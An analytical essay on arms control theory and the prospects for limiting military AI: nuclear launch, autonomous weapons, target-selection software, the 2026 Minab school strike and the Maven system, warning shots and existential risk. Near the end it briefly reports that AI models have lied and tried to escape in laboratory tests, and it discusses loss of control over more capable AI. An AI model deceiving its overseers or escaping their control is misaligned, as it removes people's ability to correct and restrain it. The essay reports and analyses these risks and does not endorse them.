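Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals so rarely agree to limit arms when an agreement would give them the same balance of power for less money than an arms race. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman answer that a country can prove its honesty by letting inspectors look anywhere, but inspectors who can find a hidden weapon will also find out where the country is weak.

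In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. The state that might arm will keep a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the two states' total gain from a deal. G is what the cheat gains by becoming armed rather than being punished, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

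The inequality sets a minimum for τ, because monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating. But with better monitoring, the inspecting state also learns more about how to attack or outbuild the country it inspects, and this sets a maximum. States can reach a deal only if the minimum is below the maximum. If inspections revealed nothing except whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

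A catastrophe would be of limited help. It might convince both states that having no deal is worse than they had thought, which would raise S and let them accept weaker monitoring, but it would not make inspections any safer.

The years after World War I are a good test, because the same governments, remembering the same war, tried to limit ships, armies and aircraft. They succeeded only with ships. The British Admiralty expected to hear about any new battleship soon enough without inspectors. Armies could expand quickly by calling up trained men, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so limits on either needed inspections. Allied inspectors had shown in Germany that such inspections were possible. But Britain refused them at home, partly because they would reveal what the navy minister called "the bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned how few military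 supplies Britain had, it might have stopped believing that Britain could defend it.

Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in Iraq before 2003. The office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so to prove that the programmes were over, he would have had to show inspectors how he was protected, while the United States was trying to overthrow him. The negotiators of the 1987 missile treaty avoided this problem. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed a sensor at one factory's gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles.

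This theory explains the absence of limits on owning weapons better than the failure of limits on using them, because nobody needed inspectors to learn that a submarine had sunk a liner. The danger of inspections is also hard to measure, since a government that does not want a deal can always claim to fear spies. Explanations of the 1972 missile limits differ too. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe think it mattered more that Soviet military missiles had moved into silos and no longer looked like space rockets. The limits did not depend on a new disaster in either account.

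Vaynman has since argued, in a new book summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), that political uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by unrest can make rivals more willing to agree. This fits the Soviet case well, since Gorbachev came to power in 1985.

Wan and colleagues sorted their 128 agreements, from 1817 to 2021, into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body checks what states do. Below that, states report on themselves, or may only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements have no oversight, as we would expect if governments usually think inspectors are too dangerous.

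Most treaties with independent inspection came in the late Cold War and the 1990s, more than forty years after World War II, when Moscow had become less secretive and the two superpowers less hostile. If great wars produced such treaties, we would expect clusters soon after 1918 and 1945 instead.

Wan and colleagues go too far when they also suggest that agreements without enforcement do nothing to slow a collapse once trust fails. Armies still mostly keep the 1899 rule on expanding bullets, which has no inspectors, and New START is no longer in force even though it had inspectors.

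### Three uses of AI

These explanations lead to very different forecasts for different military uses of AI.

Nuclear launch decisions are the most promising area for limits on military AI. Few countries have nuclear weapons, few leaders want to give a machine the power to launch them, and the line is simple because a person either makes the decision or does not. The United States and China have already agreed that a human should make the decision. Verification looks hopeless, since Scharre and Lamberth note that a rival could not observe what AI does inside a nuclear command system, and no government would let foreign inspectors study one. But verification matters less here than it did for missiles, because if one country let a machine launch its weapons, its rival would not become safer by doing the same.

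The exception is a country that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, so that it could still retaliate after such an attack. A government in that position might see real military value in automation, so a promise that nobody can check would be weak protection.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people has worse prospects, though not quite as bad as those Crootof found for a ban on autonomous weapons in general. She argued that some autonomous weapons do things no other weapon can, but her main example was reacting faster than a human, which matters most for shooting down missiles. A ban limited to weapons that target people would still allow missile defences. Soldiers could often use a remotely flown drone in place of the banned weapons, where the radio link works. A narrow ban therefore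 does better on several of her conditions. Support has also grown. About five states wanted a ban in 2014, and a large majority now votes for negotiations, despite American and Russian opposition.

Other conditions count against even a narrow ban. A bullet fired by a robot makes the same wound as one fired by a soldier, so surgeons lack the special reason to object that they had with undetectable fragments. Dozens of countries and many armed groups can build small drones. Outsiders often cannot tell what a weapon can do. Crootof mentions the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, and published reports disagree on whether it can fire by itself.

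To get around this, Scharre and Lamberth suggest banning all small armed drones that attack people, whether or not they are autonomous. The 1987 treaty similarly banned missiles of certain ranges, whatever warhead they carried. Inspectors could check a drone ban of this kind, but armies would have to give up one of the most important weapons of the war in Ukraine. A ban on autonomy alone would require armies to give up less but would be nearly impossible to check, and nobody has found a version that is both easy for armies to accept and easy to verify.

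Software that selects targets for officers to approve has the worst prospects for arms control of all. Commanders value it for its speed. Satellites cannot photograph it, and no obvious line separates helping an officer read a map from choosing whom to kill. Inspectors would need to see the army's intelligence sources and target lists, which are among its most valuable secrets. Even if a government allowed this, it could change the software as soon as the inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth also consider controlling the computer chips that AI needs, but target-selection software may need too few for this to work.

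Target-selection software also attracts less horror than its effects might justify, because the bombs are ordinary. The American strike on the school in Minab killed 168 people by the Iranian count, most of them children. Wan and colleagues cite an investigation that found the likely cause was old data in the Pentagon's Maven system, which still listed the school as a military compound. The strike would have looked the same to the families if an officer had used an outdated paper map. A ban on target-selection software would fail nearly every test these authors propose.

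## Whether a disaster involving AI would bring rules

Some catastrophes have helped states to control a weapon, as the gas casualties of World War I did. A disaster involving AI would have the same effect only if five things happened:

1. It came in time, before armies depended on the systems involved.
2. People identified AI as a cause.
3. Leaders concluded that they should restrain their use of AI.
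4. Somebody had a workable rule ready.
5. The powers that matter accepted the rule.

If each step had an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all five happening would be about one in three. At 60 percent per step, it would be about 8 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, and a very large disaster could make several steps more likely at once. But even if every step is fairly likely, it can be a mistake to count on all five happening.

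### What earlier warning shots led to

A warning shot is a harmful event, short of the worst outcome, that could move governments to act against the larger danger. The usual examples come from nuclear power, the environment and public health:

| | Cause | Remedy ready beforehand | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | Clear | Yes, in American law | Voluntary safety reviews |
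| Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | Suspected | Yes | Binding limits on chemicals in 1987 |
| Chernobyl reactor accident, 1986 | Clear | Yes | Two treaties within five months |
| Fukushima reactor accident, 2011 | Clear | Partly | Non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Disputed | Partly | Treaty in 2025, without the United States |

Chernobyl led to the fastest agreement. Swedish workers detected the fallout two days after the explosion, before Moscow had admitted anything, which made it clear that the danger crossed borders. Both superpowers already belonged to the IAEA, which had published voluntary guidelines on warning and helping other countries after an accident. Its members turned those guidelines into two treaties by September 1986. But the treaties only require governments to report accidents that could affect their neighbours and to cooperate in emergencies. They don't limit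 reactors, and the last one at Chernobyl ran until 2000. Chernobyl therefore doesn't show that an AI disaster would bring strict controls, because what states agreed to so quickly was easy to accept.

The discovery of the ozone hole led to much stricter rules on the gases suspected of causing it. Chemists had warned in 1974 that these gases, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and states signed a general treaty to protect the layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. DuPont, the largest American producer of the gases, was developing substitutes and came to support regulation. Governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987, before scientists had proved that they caused the hole. So governments can act on a suspected cause if the remedy is cheap enough.

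After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed a binding duty to improve the safety of existing reactors. The United States and Russia opposed it, and in 2015 states settled for a declaration. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments disagreed about whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Their pandemic treaty took more than three years to negotiate and left the sharing of dangerous pathogens unresolved.

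These cases fit the political scientist John Kingdon's theory, published in 1984, that governments make large changes when an urgent problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, usually only briefly. Such conditions are easy to find afterward, and five famous cases can't establish how much each condition matters. The cases probably also make rules for military AI look more likely than they are, because none involved a technology that armed forces were using to defeat one another.

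### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. The city's prosecutor later counted 156, including 120 pupils (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The death toll is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, but the strike is the most serious warning shot so far involving military AI.

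The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Commercial satellite images show walls separating the school from the base by 2017 and a football pitch in 2018, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

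Within two weeks of the strike, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's own system had carried warnings that many Iranian records were years old. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites CNN's three sources, who said that commanders set the warnings aside because they wanted to move quickly.

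AI's role is harder to establish. Central Command was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps officers choose and rank targets. According to The Decoder, the system included Anthropic's Claude model and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The school was entered into Maven under its old classification, and the system recommended it as a target.

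In March, sources told Semafor that people were to blame for the deadly strike on a school in Iran (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's investigators had found too much reliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. Some officers had expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

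These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The database already listed the school as a base, so the software does not seem to have made that mistake itself. But officers apparently trusted the software to catch the error, which it had not been built to do. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that nothing published so far establishes that AI chose the school independently. Wan and colleagues, writing in the spring, gave the algorithm a more central role than the later reporting does.

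American forces have made the same kind of mistake without modern AI. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because maps and databases had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one of which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015.

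A better case against the software is that it made an ordinary error harder to stop. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI turned faulty intelligence into strikes at unprecedented speed and left fewer chances to check it. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The government's demand for an overwhelming opening attack also explains that pace, so AI was probably a contributing cause rather than the main one.

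### What governments did after Minab

President Donald Trump at first suggested that Iran might have fired the missile. In June he said "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," as Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026) reports, and in July he said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, but the mission's report is not binding.

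The Pentagon's investigation was nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon did not release it. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Officials told reporters that the investigation was still going on.

Congress did more, but achieved little. In March more than 120 Democrats wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what part AI had played in the Minab strike. In June the Senate's armed services committee voted to cut his travel money by three-quarters until he handed over the report and several others. Three senators also introduced bills on military AI between March and June. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* links these bills to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic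 over autonomous weapons and surveillance. The strike may have helped the senators' cause, but the dispute had begun before it.

Most of these proposals would not have prevented what happened at Minab, where officers already had the authority to approve killing and used it. The bills would ban AI from launching nuclear weapons and stop autonomous weapons from killing without human authorisation. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a similar provision by Senator Mark Kelly, which the committee put into the annual defence bill. One bill, by Senator Adam Schiff, would also require records of how the military selects targets, which might at least help investigators.

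In July, Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill. AP's *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war* (2026) shows that they objected to the whole war, then in its fifth month, and not to the software. Negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a final version in October.

The most concrete response came from the military. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarising Bloomberg, reports that Central Command tightened its procedures for refreshing old targets and that the Pentagon and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the official database. These changes may well save lives, but they also give AI a larger role in choosing targets.

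The Minab strike therefore failed as a warning shot. It came late, after the Pentagon had been developing Maven since 2017 and had made it central to its operations. For months the public could not tell how much AI had to do with the strike, and the government that knew most was withholding its findings. Clearer proof would probably not have been enough, because when the military's own officials blamed over-reliance on AI, the military responded by improving the AI.

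The Pentagon had abandoned a partial remedy. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that a programme launched in 2022 called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the school, and a review was not mandatory. Restoring those jobs would have been simpler than writing a treaty on AI, but it would have slowed the choice of targets, and the administration wanted speed.

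China's defence ministry warned of a "technological runaway", according to TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*. The warning required no concession from China, since the software was American. The strike did not persuade the United States to support a treaty on autonomous weapons in November.

### Blaming the machine

Governments can also exaggerate the part AI played. Cohen's *The First International Crisis of Artificial Intelligence* borrows a scenario in which a Russian air-defence system shoots down a Turkish aircraft and Russia says that its autonomous monitoring may have malfunctioned, which Turkey cannot check. The crisis might calm if Turkey's leaders believe this explanation. But if governments learn that they can excuse an attack this way, they have less reason to want clear records of who decided what.

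AI's role would be even harder to prove in a disaster away from the battlefield. If terrorists released a pathogen that they had designed with a chatbot's help, its genes might not show that a chatbot was involved. The proof could be in the chatbot company's records, but the company might have deleted them or might not want to share them.

The public may be readier than investigators to blame AI. Semafor noted how quickly people blamed AI for Minab, and suggested that they will judge deaths caused by automation differently from deaths caused by humans. A widespread belief that AI caused a disaster might lead to rules as effectively as proof would, but those rules could cover the wrong systems.

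### Shocks that speed up competition

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It hurt nobody, but the rocket that carried it could also carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States. Within a year the Americans had founded NASA and the research agency now called DARPA, passed a law to fund scientific education and accelerated their missile programmes. Kennedy and other politicians complained of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but Kennedy's government still built about a thousand long-range missiles.

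A military shock involving AI could easily lead other countries to compete for the same weapons, as Sputnik led the United States to compete in space. If one country's drones destroyed a rival's air force in an afternoon, other governments would be horrified, but they would also want the same drones, much as Britain copied Germany's use of gas after Ypres. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces used only unmanned machines to capture a Russian position. Foreign generals watching would mostly have noticed that no Ukrainian soldier had to take part in the assault.

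A disaster caused by a malfunction gives armies less reason to copy the weapon, but they can still conclude that they need a better version. Restraint is most likely when AI has done great harm and achieved nothing useful, and the problem has no obvious technical fix. An accidental clash between two sides' autonomous weapons might meet these conditions if neither side gained from it and both could see what had happened. The superpowers were in a similar position after the Cuban missile crisis, when each had been frightened by its own actions as well as its rival's.

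Leaders may also use a shock to do something they already wanted to do. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the Iraq War as an example. The United States overthrew Iraq's government after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although that government had little to do with them, and some American officials had wanted to overthrow it for years. In principle, people who want strict limits on AI could use a disaster in the same way, but so could companies and generals who want more AI.

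### Dangers that leave no one to learn

People usually make a technology safer by trial and error. Something fails, investigators find out why, and engineers or governments change what they do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that this cannot work for existential risks, which could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. After such a disaster, nobody would be able to apply the lesson. Toby Ord, another philosopher, added in *The Precipice* (2020) that our laws and institutions also developed by trial and error, so we should not expect them to be ready for such a danger.

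If Bostrom and Ord are right, the "necessary" version of the catastrophe-first claim implies that states would never control a weapon whose first catastrophe killed everyone. Historians can't settle whether this is true, because nobody would survive to record a failure to control such a weapon.

The argument applies to some military uses of AI much more than to others:

- **Mistaken strikes**, like the one at Minab. It does not apply. The victims cannot recover, but armies and governments can learn from what happened.
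- **A conventional war that machines start or widen.** It mostly does not apply. Such a war could kill millions and still leave governments able to make rules, as the world wars did.
- **A nuclear war that begins with a false warning or bad advice from AI.** It largely applies. Ord put the risk of nuclear war causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at only about 1 in 1,000, because he thought that humanity would probably survive one. But the countries that fought it might no longer have governments capable of learning anything.
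- **Losing control of AI systems more capable than people**, especially ones connected to weapons. It applies fully. Ord put the risk from AI that does not share human aims at about 1 in 10 over the same period. Both figures are his personal judgements.

One reply is that we can learn about larger accidents from smaller ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's website gives the example of Apollo 1, the spacecraft in which a fire killed three astronauts during a rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, including damaged wiring and a cabin full of pure oxygen. After they redesigned it, six of the seven crews sent to land on the Moon succeeded. By contrast, when an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

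This difference is real, but Minab illustrates it poorly. Investigators could trace that failure because it involved databases, deadlines and officers' decisions. They would find it much harder to explain why a neural network in a drone had attacked a bus.

The website also argues that a limited disaster would come from weak AI, and so would teach people about weak AI. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI for defence. This argument assumes that AI will not become dangerous on a larger scale until it is too competent to fail visibly, though a system could well try something very harmful and do it badly. But the website points out that models have already lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and describes humanity's response as "a collective shrug."

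### Is it reasonable to wait?

Allison and many others expect little serious control of AI without a disaster. They have a good psychological argument, which is that AI risk is abstract, most people have never studied it, and people change their minds more readily after seeing victims than after reading forecasts. Minab suggests that even seeing victims may not be enough, at least when the victims are on the enemy's side.

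Other people who worry about AI think that concern is already growing fast enough without a disaster. They expect lost jobs and frightening demonstrations to build support for limits. They also argue that past disasters are a misleading guide, since politicians could usually let others bear the danger, whereas an AI that escaped control would threaten the politicians too. Governments did understand what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had exploded one, but they responded by building them. UN votes on autonomous weapons are also mixed evidence, since support for negotiations is broad but the United States now opposes them.

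Yudkowsky and Soares think it is reckless to wait for a disaster, because people learn from one only if they have prepared for it. Their main example is research that makes viruses more dangerous. Biologists had warned about it for years, and COVID-19 might have come from a laboratory, yet governments had not agreed on a global ban by 2025. The dispute over the virus's origin weakens this example, because opponents of a ban could easily reply that it may not have come from a laboratory.

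Better evidence comes from the political scientist Thomas Birkland, who compared how the US Congress responded to natural disasters. Earthquakes led to more new policy than hurricanes, although American earthquakes had not been deadlier. Birkland attributed the difference to an organised community of scientists and engineers who had proposals ready. Similarly, diplomats agreed on the 1963 test ban quickly because they already had a draft.

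Someone who thinks a disaster has to come first therefore has as much reason to write rules now as someone who hopes to prevent one. Deciding what the rules should cover is harder. The CCW's experts will deal only with autonomous weapons, so their text will not apply if an officer approves a computer's bad recommendation and another school is hit.
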